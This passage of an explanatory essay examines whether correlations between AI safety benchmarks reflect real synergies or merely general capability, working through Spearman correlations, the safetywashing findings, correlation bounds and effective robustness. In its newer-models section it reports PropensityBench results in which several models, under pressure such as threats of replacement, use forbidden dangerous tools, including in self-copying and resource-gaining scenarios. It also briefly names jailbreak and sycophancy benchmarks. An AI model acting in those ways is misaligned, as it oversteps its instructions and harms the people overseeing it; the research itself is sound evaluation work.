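# General capability as a confounder in apparent synergies between AI safety properties

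## What a synergy between safety properties is, and how capability can imitate one

Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence divide the subject into traits that a system ought to have. It should answer truthfully, refuse to help with a crime, admit doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and keep working when its input is garbled or hostile. Developers test large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text) for many of these traits, and a model that scores well on one test often scores well on others. The hopeful explanation is that the traits support each other, so that work on truthfulness, for example, also makes a model somewhat more robust. The other is that some models are better at nearly everything, including safety tests. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and researchers need to know that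 to judge how far progress on one trait will improve the others.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions written to draw out common human misconceptions, and a model does well by not repeating them. AdvGLUE takes questions from an ordinary test of language understanding and alters them with typos, swapped words, paraphrases and stray sentences. Suppose a researcher runs thirty chat models through both tests and finds that the models that repeat fewer misconceptions also cope better with the altered text. She concludes that truthfulness and robustness go together, and that money spent on making models truthful will also make them harder to fool. Data that could prompt such a conclusion is easy to find. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) evaluated 30 models and plotted calibration, robustness, fairness, social bias, toxicity and efficiency each against accuracy.

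Her conclusion is plausible. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studies models that give up a correct answer when the prompt pressures them. In its account, a model's truth margin is how strongly it favours the true answer before any pressure, and the model flips only if the pressure exceeds that margin. A typo is a different kind of pressure from a user's insistence, but the same explanation may apply. Training that widened the margin could make a model both more truthful and more robust to damaged input, and that would be a real link between the two properties. But a larger model might also have wider margins because it was trained on more text, without any truthfulness research.

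### The terms

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A safety property is a trait that the makers of a safety benchmark say it measures, whether or not it does. Desai and colleagues point out that makers often describe the concept loosely, so when two benchmarks with the same label rank models differently, one may be a bad test, or both may be good tests of different things.

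Cresswell's *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) broadly defines robustness as a model's ability to maintain its performance and reliability under varied conditions. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) defines truthfulness as giving factually correct answers from the knowledge the model has, without needlessly withholding information, and distinguishes it from refusal, which means blocking responses to harmful requests. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

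General capability is the shared ability that makes a model do well across most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers often summarize it as a single capability score for each model. Scale is related but distinct. It refers to the number of adjustable values inside the model (its parameters) and the amount of text and computation used to train it. Increasing scale usually increases capability.

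In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than security and speed are in ordinary computing. A more capable system has fewer accidents but can do more harm if misused. A system that fits human preferences better may simply be more intelligent, because people prefer intelligent assistants. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

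A synergy is a causal link by which improving one safety property improves another. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) uses a similar term, "accordant", for two dimensions when satisfying one helps to achieve the other, or when each promotes the other. Its main example is robustness and explainability (how well people can follow the reasons for a model's output). It first reports a correlation between the two, then supplies the kind of evidence a causal claim needs by citing experiments that train for one trait and measure the other. The experiments cover both directions, which matters because a link may run only one way. Cresswell, who surveys harmful interactions but allows that helpful ones exist, draws an arrow from A to B when applying a method for A damages B, and treats the arrow from B to A as a separate question. Synergies can be drawn the same way, with arrows that mark benefits instead of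 damage.

Complementarity is a relation between research programmes. Two programmes are complementary when progress in one makes progress in the other cheaper.

### How scores can rise together without a link

Researchers usually measure "rising together" by rank correlation. For the thirty models, this means ranking them from best to worst on TruthfulQA and again on AdvGLUE, then comparing the two orders. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. When no models tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With five models, if only the top two swap places, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only ranks affect ρ, which suits benchmarks because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on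 another.

A synergy has a direction, but the coefficient is the same whichever test comes first. It is also calculated from thirty finished models, none of which anyone has improved. Its value depends on which models are included. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Differences in capability could easily put both lists in the same order across so wide a range, but would be much less able to do so among ten models of one size.

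In a primary school, pupils with bigger feet read better on average, because older children have had more time to grow and to learn. Age is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two quantities correlate without either affecting the other. A teacher could check this by comparing only the nine-year-olds, among whom most of the pattern should vanish, or by giving some six-year-olds larger shoes and testing whether their reading improves.

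Model scale can be a confounder, as age can. A new model with more parameters, trained on more text, is more likely to have seen corrections of common misconceptions as well as the misconceptions themselves, so its TruthfulQA score rises. It has also seen more misspellings and more ways of phrasing the same thing, so its AdvGLUE score rises too. Scale also helps on AdvGLUE because a model that cannot answer the clean question is unlikely to answer the altered version. Both scores can rise without the developer working on truthfulness or robustness. If each score has a linear correlation of 0.8 with capability and the two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which many people would take for a solid link.

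The school comparison is imperfect because everyone knows beforehand that feet have nothing to do with reading, whereas truthfulness and robustness might be related, and the truth margin is some reason to think they are. A confounder and a real synergy can both affect the same table of scores. Showing that capability could have produced a correlation therefore doesn't refute the synergy, but it does mean that other evidence is needed to support it.

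Two benchmarks may also measure the same property. Ren and colleagues warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names. If TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE both turned out to be tests of general ability, they would not be measuring two separate properties that could have a synergy.

### Three claims that people run together

The researcher with the thirty models moved from one claim to another without noticing, and a further claim about money came along with it. Set out separately, they are:

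- The scores for two safety properties rise together across models.
- Improving one property improves the other in the same model.
- One research programme makes the other cheaper.

The claim about scores describes a population of models, which is enough for some purposes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from a developer who compares models on a single safety score to choose one as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. This developer needs to know whether another benchmark would rank the candidates the same way. If the rankings match, the reason they agree hardly matters to the choice.

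To test whether improving one safety property improves another, researchers have to alter a model and measure it before and after. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tests the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. It uses the same TruthfulQA questions both times, and also tests bias, ethics and privacy. Each model's size stays the same, so size cannot explain a difference between the two sets of results.

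A claim that improving one safety property also improves another is always partly a claim about the method used. Developers can raise a truthfulness score by teaching a model more facts or by teaching it not to answer when unsure, and there is no reason to expect both methods to affect robustness in the same way. Improving one property can also worsen another. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* describes how sensitive words in a harmless question may trigger a refusal that suppresses an accurate answer. Work meant to make the model safer then makes it less truthful "by omission".

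Scores can rise together without any such effect, as in the shoe example. People less often consider that the effect can exist without the scores rising together. If every developer gives its models much the same truthfulness training, the models will hardly differ in what that training does, so a comparison between them won't show a real effect on robustness. A correlation across models, whether weak or strong, is therefore poor evidence of whether a synergy exists.

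The claim about research programmes concerns how much work one programme saves another. Suppose a team studying truthfulness builds a tool for reading off which answer a model favours internally, and a team studying robustness uses it and saves a year of work. The programmes are complementary even if making a model more truthful does nothing for its robustness. Or suppose truthfulness training does make models somewhat more robust, but only by fixing easy problems that the robustness team could have fixed in an afternoon. Then there is a synergy, but the robustness team saves almost no work. Someone dividing a budget between the two teams needs to know how much work would be saved, and neither a correlation nor a training experiment measures that directly.

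Careful writers also blur these claims. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (Huang, Gao et al., 2025) examines whether a model's helpfulness and harmlessness trade off or can improve together. It cites an earlier study, TrustLLM, as evidence that some strategies improve both at once, and shortly afterwards cites the same study for a positive correlation between them. If the correlation is the evidence, it does not show that any strategy improves both. The paper does add, in the same paragraph, Ren and colleagues' warning that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability.

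### What each kind of evidence can tell apart

Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models. Correlating each safety benchmark with a capability score identifies the benchmarks on which a model could gain just by becoming more capable, but it doesn't show whether two properties have some further link. Effective robustness, the accuracy a model keeps on altered data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts, distinguishes a model that handles altered data unusually well from one that is merely more accurate. Partial correlation measures the association that remains between two safety scores after adjusting both for capability, but it is only as good as the capability measure. Some benchmarks are designed to separate good behaviour from inability, for instance by checking whether a model that did no harm could have done it. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden dimensions behind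 many scores and can distinguish one shared ability from several, but it cannot show what produced them. Comparing models within one developer and then between developers can show whether two properties go together only because certain companies train for both.

Other researchers change a model and measure which of its other properties change. Post-training experiments, which apply instruction, preference or safety data to a single base model, rule out scale as the explanation. They are weaker evidence that the gain in one property caused the gain in the other, because the training data may have taught both. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs deliberately perturbed to fool it, shows whether work on robustness itself carries over to other properties at a fixed model size. These experiments still require causal reasoning, because capability may be a mediator, a step through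 which one property affects another, as well as a common cause, and the same scores can fit either account.

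## Correlations between safety benchmarks and capability across models

Researchers can test whether capability explains the agreement between safety scores by measuring each model's capability and checking how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with it. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 for several dozen language models, and say they were the first to do so. Their models are now out of date, and some of their figures were questionable even at the time, but the method is simple to repeat on newer models.

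### From twelve tests to one capability score

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and analysed the two groups separately. The figures below are for the chat models unless stated otherwise. All the models were open ones that anyone can download, including Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 1.5, Mistral and Falcon. The main analysis leaves out closed models such as GPT-4o, partly because it was hard to obtain the probabilities they assign to each possible answer.

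They ran every model on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths word problems), the harder mathematics benchmark MATH, and MedQA (medical exam questions). This gave a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. To put the columns on one scale, they subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 in the MMLU column means the model scored one standard deviation above the mean on MMLU.

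The next step, principal component analysis, turns the twelve columns into one. Imagine plotting just two of the columns against each other, with a dot for each model. If strong models do well on both tests, the dots form a long, thin cloud that runs from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capability score is its position along that direction. With two standardized columns that correlate positively, the direction is always the diagonal. A model one standard deviation above average on one test and half a standard deviation above on the other therefore scores (1 + 0.5)/√2, or about 1.06. With twelve columns the cloud has twelve dimensions and each test gets its own weight:

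capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

Here Bᵢⱼ is the model's standardized score on test j, wⱼ is that test's weight, and the squared weights add up to 1.

The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. If the twelve tests were unrelated, it would account for about a twelfth, or somewhat more by chance with so few models, so the tests have a lot in common. But the 70.8% adds little to the average correlation between the tests, which Ren and colleagues report as 0.675. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.675, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variance. The 70.8% doesn't show that one underlying ability produces the scores.

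Capability scores range from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. Zero is the group's average, so adding or removing models changes every model's score. Size matters a great deal, but Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 1.10, ahead of Qwen 1.5 with 72 billion at 0.76.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on the safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher number always means safer. For example, they counted the share of attacks on a model that failed. A safety benchmark's capability correlation is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the models' capability scores. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as percentages, so their 81.2% is 0.812 here.

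They also correlated each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used to train the model. For 21 of the 26 chat models, they could find this figure or estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Many safety benchmarks have the same question-and-answer format as the twelve capability tests, and this might produce agreement by itself. Using training compute avoids that problem, but it isn't an independent check, because compute and the capability score correlate at 0.965 among the base models.

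### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

| Group | Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral judgements | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| High | ANLI | Draws correct inferences from passages chosen to fool earlier models | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| High | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 0.812 | 0.831 |
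| High | MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that a model acting as judge rates highly | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| High | AdvGLUE | Understands text with typos and other alterations | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| High | Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Middling | AdvGLUE++ | Understands text altered by stronger attacks | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Low | Discrim-Eval | Makes similar decisions whatever a person's age, sex or race | 0.332 | 0.342 |
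| Low | CrowS-Pairs | Doesn't favour stereotyped sentences | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| Negative | GCG jailbreaks | Resists harmful requests with a computed string of characters added | −0.284 | −0.092 |
| Negative | Human-written jailbreaks | Resists harmful requests inside prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| Negative | TAP jailbreaks | Resists harmful requests that another model keeps rewording | −0.428 | −0.225 |
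| Negative | Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| Negative | WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Negative | WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.860 | −0.857 |
| Negative | WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 | −0.911 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested are strongly correlated with capability and compute. That half includes TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE, both of which the researcher with the thirty models used.

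AdvGLUE alters questions from a benchmark called GLUE. The unaltered questions have a capability correlation of 0.617, so the alterations didn't separate robustness from ordinary skill at all. One likely reason is that they were tuned to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two much earlier language models. AdvGLUE++, whose alterations were tuned against chat models, has a lower correlation.

More capable models do better on AdvGLUE but, if anything, worse on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to carry out a request it should refuse. Both kinds of test are called "robustness" benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found the same split in image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally confusing photographs, correlates at 0.979 with ordinary accuracy. Robustness to PGD, an attack that calculates small pixel changes aimed at the model under test, correlates at −0.418 among image models trained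 against such attacks.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge differ from benchmarks of moral behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, and capable models can. The sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI, which records harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games, measure what a model tends to do, and capable models do worse on both (MACHIAVELLI's main score has a correlation of −0.499 with capability). They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, and they are right, because it is an after-the-fact explanation of only a few benchmarks.

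The correlation between WMDP safety scores and general capability is negative almost by construction. WMDP is a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, and a model scores as safer the more of them it gets wrong. More capable models tend to get fewer wrong, since a model that knows more chemistry, for example, will usually know more dangerous chemistry too.

### How large is a large correlation?

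For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skill. TruthfulQA, ANLI and ETHICS correlate with the capability score as strongly as those exams correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues also use the average correlation between pairs of capability tests, 0.675, as a reference point, and they count any correlation below 0.40 as low.

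These comparisons slightly favor the argument, because both yardsticks compare two single tests, while a capability correlation compares one test with a composite of twelve. The composite averages out the quirks of its parts, so a single test will tend to correlate more closely with it than with another single test. A fairer yardstick is how well the twelve capability tests correlate with their composite. These correlations average 0.83 and range from 0.615 for MATH to 0.897 for MedQA, though they are slightly inflated because each test is part of the composite. By this standard, TruthfulQA, at 0.812, looks like a typical capability test. It correlates with the composite more closely than MATH does, even though only MATH is part of the composite.

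Under the 0.40 threshold, negative correlations also count as low, whatever their size. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI's −0.499 as a low correlation, which makes sense for safetywashing, since nobody can pass off a gain in capability as progress on safety if it makes the safety score worse. But someone looking for synergies needs the size of the correlation regardless of sign, because sycophancy's −0.668 is as strong a link to capability as +0.668 would be.

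Ren and colleagues take a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability as a sign that the benchmark is probably measuring capability. That is the simplest explanation, and I find it hard to doubt for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which consists of factual questions. But the correlation would be the same if truthfulness were a separate trait that more capable models acquire more easily, or if the companies that can afford the largest training runs also trained their models most carefully for truthfulness.

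A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero, and partial noise also lowers the correlation. If half of the variance in a benchmark's scores is noise and the rest correlates with capability at 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57, and the benchmark will look more distinct from capability than it is.

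### What this implies for two safety properties

Ren and colleagues correlated each safety benchmark with capability but not with the other safety benchmarks. Their figures still limit what the correlations between safety benchmarks could be. As before, two scores linked only through capability should correlate at the product of their capability correlations. For TruthfulQA and ETHICS, that is 0.812 × 0.822, or about 0.67, the same as the average correlation between two capability tests.

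There is also a hard limit. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle between two arrows, where arrows that point the same way correspond to a correlation of 1 and arrows at right angles to a correlation of 0. A correlation of 0.812 means that the TruthfulQA arrow lies 35.7° from the capability arrow. The ETHICS arrow lies 34.7° from it. The two can't be further from each other than the sum of those angles, 70.4°, and the cosine of 70.4° is 0.335. In general, if two safety scores correlate with capability at a and b, the correlation r between them has to satisfy

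ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The rule applies to Spearman correlations because they are ordinary correlations calculated on ranks, but all three rankings must cover the same models.

| Pair | Expected if capability is the only link | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and ETHICS | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
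| TruthfulQA and CrowS-Pairs | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sycophancy and WMDP (biological) | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| TruthfulQA and sycophancy | −0.54 | −0.98 | −0.11 |

Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.67 between TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores on these 26 models. She may take this as good evidence that truthfulness and moral judgement support each other, but capability alone would produce the same correlation. Even if the two traits damaged each other as much as their correlations with capability allow, she would still find a positive correlation of about a third. The sensible baseline is therefore 0.67, not zero. A correlation of 0.85 would be a reason to look for a further link between the traits, and one of 0.45 would hint at a conflict.

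If general capability were the only link between TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE, their expected correlation would be 0.53, which is the figure to use in the thirty-model example. The possible correlations between TruthfulQA and CrowS-Pairs span a wide range because CrowS-Pairs scores correlate only weakly with capability. A strong correlation between those two benchmarks would be harder to attribute to capability.

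I think people are most likely to misread the benchmarks on which more capable models score worse. Sycophancy and hazardous knowledge both get worse as models get more capable, so the two safety scores should correlate at about 0.58. This happens because the weakest models score well on both, but a reader of the score table could conclude that training a model not to flatter its users also helps remove its knowledge about pathogens. Scores on TruthfulQA and sycophancy have to correlate negatively across this group of models, regardless of how training for one affects the other, and a reader could easily mistake this for a trade-off between telling the truth and standing up to the user.

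### Why the same benchmark gives different figures

A benchmark can often be scored in several ways, and the choice can change its correlation with capability. On TruthfulQA, the 0.812 comes from the multiple-choice version. Ren and colleagues also had models write their own answers, which GPT-4o judged. The share of truthful answers correlated with capability at 0.328, while a score that also required the answers to be informative correlated at 0.729. The two differ because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a weak model can score well on truthfulness alone by saying little. Using 0.328 instead of 0.812 lowers the expected correlation between TruthfulQA and ETHICS from 0.67 to 0.27.

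Parts of a single benchmark can differ as much. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot invented content, and its correlation with capability is 0.89 for dialogues and 0.18 for question answering. The correlation for calibration also depends on which error measure is used. BBQ, a test of social bias, has disambiguated questions, which can be answered from the passage, and ambiguous ones, which can't and which a biased model answers with a stereotype. The correlation with capability is −0.373 for the ambiguous questions and 0.768 for the disambiguated ones, because the latter mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions only as a contrast, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

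A benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on which models are compared. For CrowS-Pairs it is 0.285 among chat models and −0.316 among base models. For human-written jailbreaks it is −0.314 among chat models and −0.792 among base models. The jailbreak correlation is probably stronger among base models because they have no refusal training, so they differ mainly in how competently they carry out a harmful request. Chat models also differ in how much refusal training their developers gave them, which weakens the correlation.

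Some of the variation is probably due to chance, because 26 models is a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around TruthfulQA's 0.812 runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, which doesn't change the conclusion. The interval around CrowS-Pairs' 0.285 runs from about −0.12 to 0.61. For human-written jailbreaks it runs from −0.63 to 0.08, and the interval for GCG is similar. Of the three jailbreak results for chat models, only TAP's is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The approximation also treats the models as independent, but eight of the 26 are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes, so the true uncertainty is larger. I would trust the strong correlations in the table and treat anything between about −0.4 and 0.4 as weak and of unknown sign.

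A rank correlation also does not show how much models' scores differ. Ren and colleagues report that MACHIAVELLI scores barely differ between models, so the −0.499 correlation describes the order of models that behave almost alike. On MoralChoice, another test of moral judgement, most models score close to 100%, so tiny differences decide the ranking.

### Newer models

Ren and colleagues' chat models date from 2024 or earlier. When they recalculated the capability scores with GPT-4o included, it already scored well above all the others. Their correlations are best read as describing models of that period, especially since Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may once have measured something separate from capability and stopped doing so as models improved.

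*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve mostly newer models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It gave each model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that the instructions explicitly forbade as dangerous. The tasks involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or an AI system copying itself and gaining resources. The safe tool always returned an error that the model could not fix. The model then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it used the forbidden tool at any point. Scores ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

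Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with each model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The correlation between the rating and safety (100 minus the percentage) was about 0.10, and they conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to do harm. With twelve models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are consistent with no relationship or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

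The Chatbot Arena rating is a problematic measure of capability. Ren and colleagues treated it as an alignment benchmark and found that it correlated at 0.621 with their capability score, which combines twelve tests. If that correlation still holds for the newer models, a benchmark that correlates with the Arena rating at 0.10 could correlate with the twelve-test score at anything from −0.72 to 0.84.

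The individual scores in PropensityBench are more informative than the coefficient. Strong models appear at both ends of the list. Claude Sonnet 4 (12.2%) is close to o3, while all three Gemini models score between 68% and 79%, which suggests the developer's training choices matter more here than capability. The order also depends heavily on test conditions. Without pressure, the two models with 8 billion parameters were the worst, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the three best at 3.7%. Under pressure it rose to 77.8%, the second-worst result. Sehwag and colleagues calculated their correlation from the scores under pressure. Without pressure, the more capable of the same twelve models might well have scored as safer.

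When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. Almost every model would have scored full marks on a benchmark made up of only that question. This result, from a much newer set of models, fits the distinction between moral knowledge and moral behaviour.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests the advice language models give to people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as refugees without papers or workers who can't leave their employer. In each of its 400 messages, someone asks for help without stating the constraint. One message is from a girl who watches her twin brother leave for school each morning, and is based on Afghanistan's ban on secondary schooling for girls. A language model scored 15 models' replies from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. The harm score reflects whether following the advice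 could get the person injured, arrested or punished by family or community, and a higher score means safer advice.

Iranmanesh and colleagues say that safety does not follow capability, but their capability score measures whether the user could act on the advice, not the model's general capability. They take the term from the economist Amartya Sen, for whom a person's capabilities are the things she is really able to do. Their evidence is that no model averages above 3.08 on harm, and that some large gains in capability bring little safety. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on harm.

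Their published scores nonetheless give a correlation of about 0.92 between capability, as they define it, and safety across the 15 models. Much of this comes from four weak models that score below 2 on capability and around 2 on harm, and without them the correlation falls to about 0.65. These figures are not capability correlations of the kind that Ren and colleagues calculated, but they show how much a few weak models can raise a coefficient. Using a single judge may also raise both figures, since a judge that scores a reply highly on one dimension may score it higher on the others too. Iranmanesh and colleagues did, however, find good agreement between the judge's scores and those of human annotators.

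In HearsayBench, safety and capability correlate strongly across the full range of models, but hardly at all between Sonnet and Opus. The 0.92 correlation mostly reflects how far the four weakest models are behind the rest. The step from Sonnet to Opus is therefore a better guide for a developer who wants to know whether the next model will give safer advice.

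## Effective robustness: scoring a property relative to accuracy

A safety benchmark whose scores mostly track capability can still be informative about a model that departs from the pattern. If models of a certain capability usually score about 60% and one scores 66%, capability doesn't explain the extra six points. Image classification researchers have a standard way to calculate this surplus. They needed one because classifiers that do better on familiar images usually also do better on unfamiliar ones, so a higher score on unfamiliar images didn't prove that a new method had made a classifier more robust.

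### Accuracy on the line

A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly when they come from the same source as its training images. Its shifted accuracy is its accuracy on images from a different source, such as another set of cameras or another hospital. Older theory limits the gap between the two, but within those limits, classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can still have very different shifted accuracy.

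Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a much tighter relation in *Accuracy on the Line*, which covered more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The points usually fell close to a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

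| Training images | Shifted test images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of the same categories | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | ImageNet-V2, a later collection of the same categories | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
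| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training it longer, or adding training images from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

The relation is linear only after a change of scale. Going from 89% to 99% accuracy removes ten of every eleven errors, while going from 50% to 60% removes one in five, though both are gains of ten points. The probit scale accounts for this by stretching the ends of the range. It replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), has nearly the same effect.

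Miller and colleagues suggest a simple reason for the line. Suppose there are two categories, and the images in each form a round cloud of points. A classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary has accuracy Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread. The probit of its accuracy is therefore m. If the shift multiplies the distances by α and the spread by γ, every classifier's m becomes (α/γ)m, so all the classifiers fall on a line with slope α/γ. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, which scatters classifiers around the line, but this scatter shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

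The argument relies on the direction of the shift being independent of the classifier. An attacker who studies the classifier before choosing the direction breaks that assumption, and Miller and colleagues say that accuracy under such attacks doesn't follow a linear trend.

Some shifts that involve no attacker don't produce a clean line either. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the pictures, it was 0.93, which fits their theory. The worst case was Camelyon17, where classifiers look for tumours in breast tissue images and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

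### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already made a yardstick out of such lines. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and argued that ordinary accuracy acts as a confounder when people compare classifiers on shifted images. Their remedy was to fit the line to 78 standard models, trained without any special work on robustness, and measure every model's distance from it:

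β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, expit turns a logit back into a percentage, and β(x) is the accuracy under distribution shift expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. A standard model should have an effective robustness of about zero.

Take a line with w = 0.717 and b = −0.382, and two models, A and B.

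| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Value on the line | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| B | 88% | 74% | 70% | −4 |

B is the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct labels, because it has the higher raw score on shifted images. But a standard model as accurate as B would have scored 74%, so nothing B's developers did made it unusually robust. A is more useful for studying what improves robustness.

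The drop from ordinary to shifted accuracy is an unreliable measure of effective robustness because its expected size depends on the model's ordinary accuracy. A standard model on the line falls from 50% to about 41%, from 75% to 60%, and from 95% to about 85%. A ten-point drop is therefore normal at 95% and unusually small at 75%.

A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse, as Miller and colleagues point out. If a standard model has 88% ordinary accuracy and 74% shifted accuracy on a ten-category task, replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers these to 49% and 42%. The line gives just under 40% shifted accuracy for a model with 49% ordinary accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of about +2. A language model that refused half of all questions could benefit in the same way, because its capability score would fall while its score for avoiding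 harm might rise.

For this reason Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy after an intervention minus its shifted accuracy before. In the guessing example it is −32 points. If B were A after further training, its relative robustness would be +4 even though its effective robustness had fallen from +6 to −4. Taori and colleagues ask for gains on both measures, and few of their models showed both. Adversarially trained models (trained on images altered to fool them) averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of small changes between video frames. On the same test, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for one common architecture, so the training lowered shifted accuracy on average.

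### What beat the line, and which line

Most of the robustness methods that Taori and colleagues tested produced models on or near the line for natural shifts. Methods that helped with artificial changes, such as blur or computed pixel attacks, often did little for photographs from a new source. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of images, and its gains were small. Among accurate models on ImageNet-V2, the three best had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. Another model trained on the same 300 million images as the 1.1-point model scored −0.23, so more data did not always help.

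Several studies then reported much larger surpluses for models trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with captions found on the web. A CLIP model can label ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet, by comparing each picture with a description of each category.

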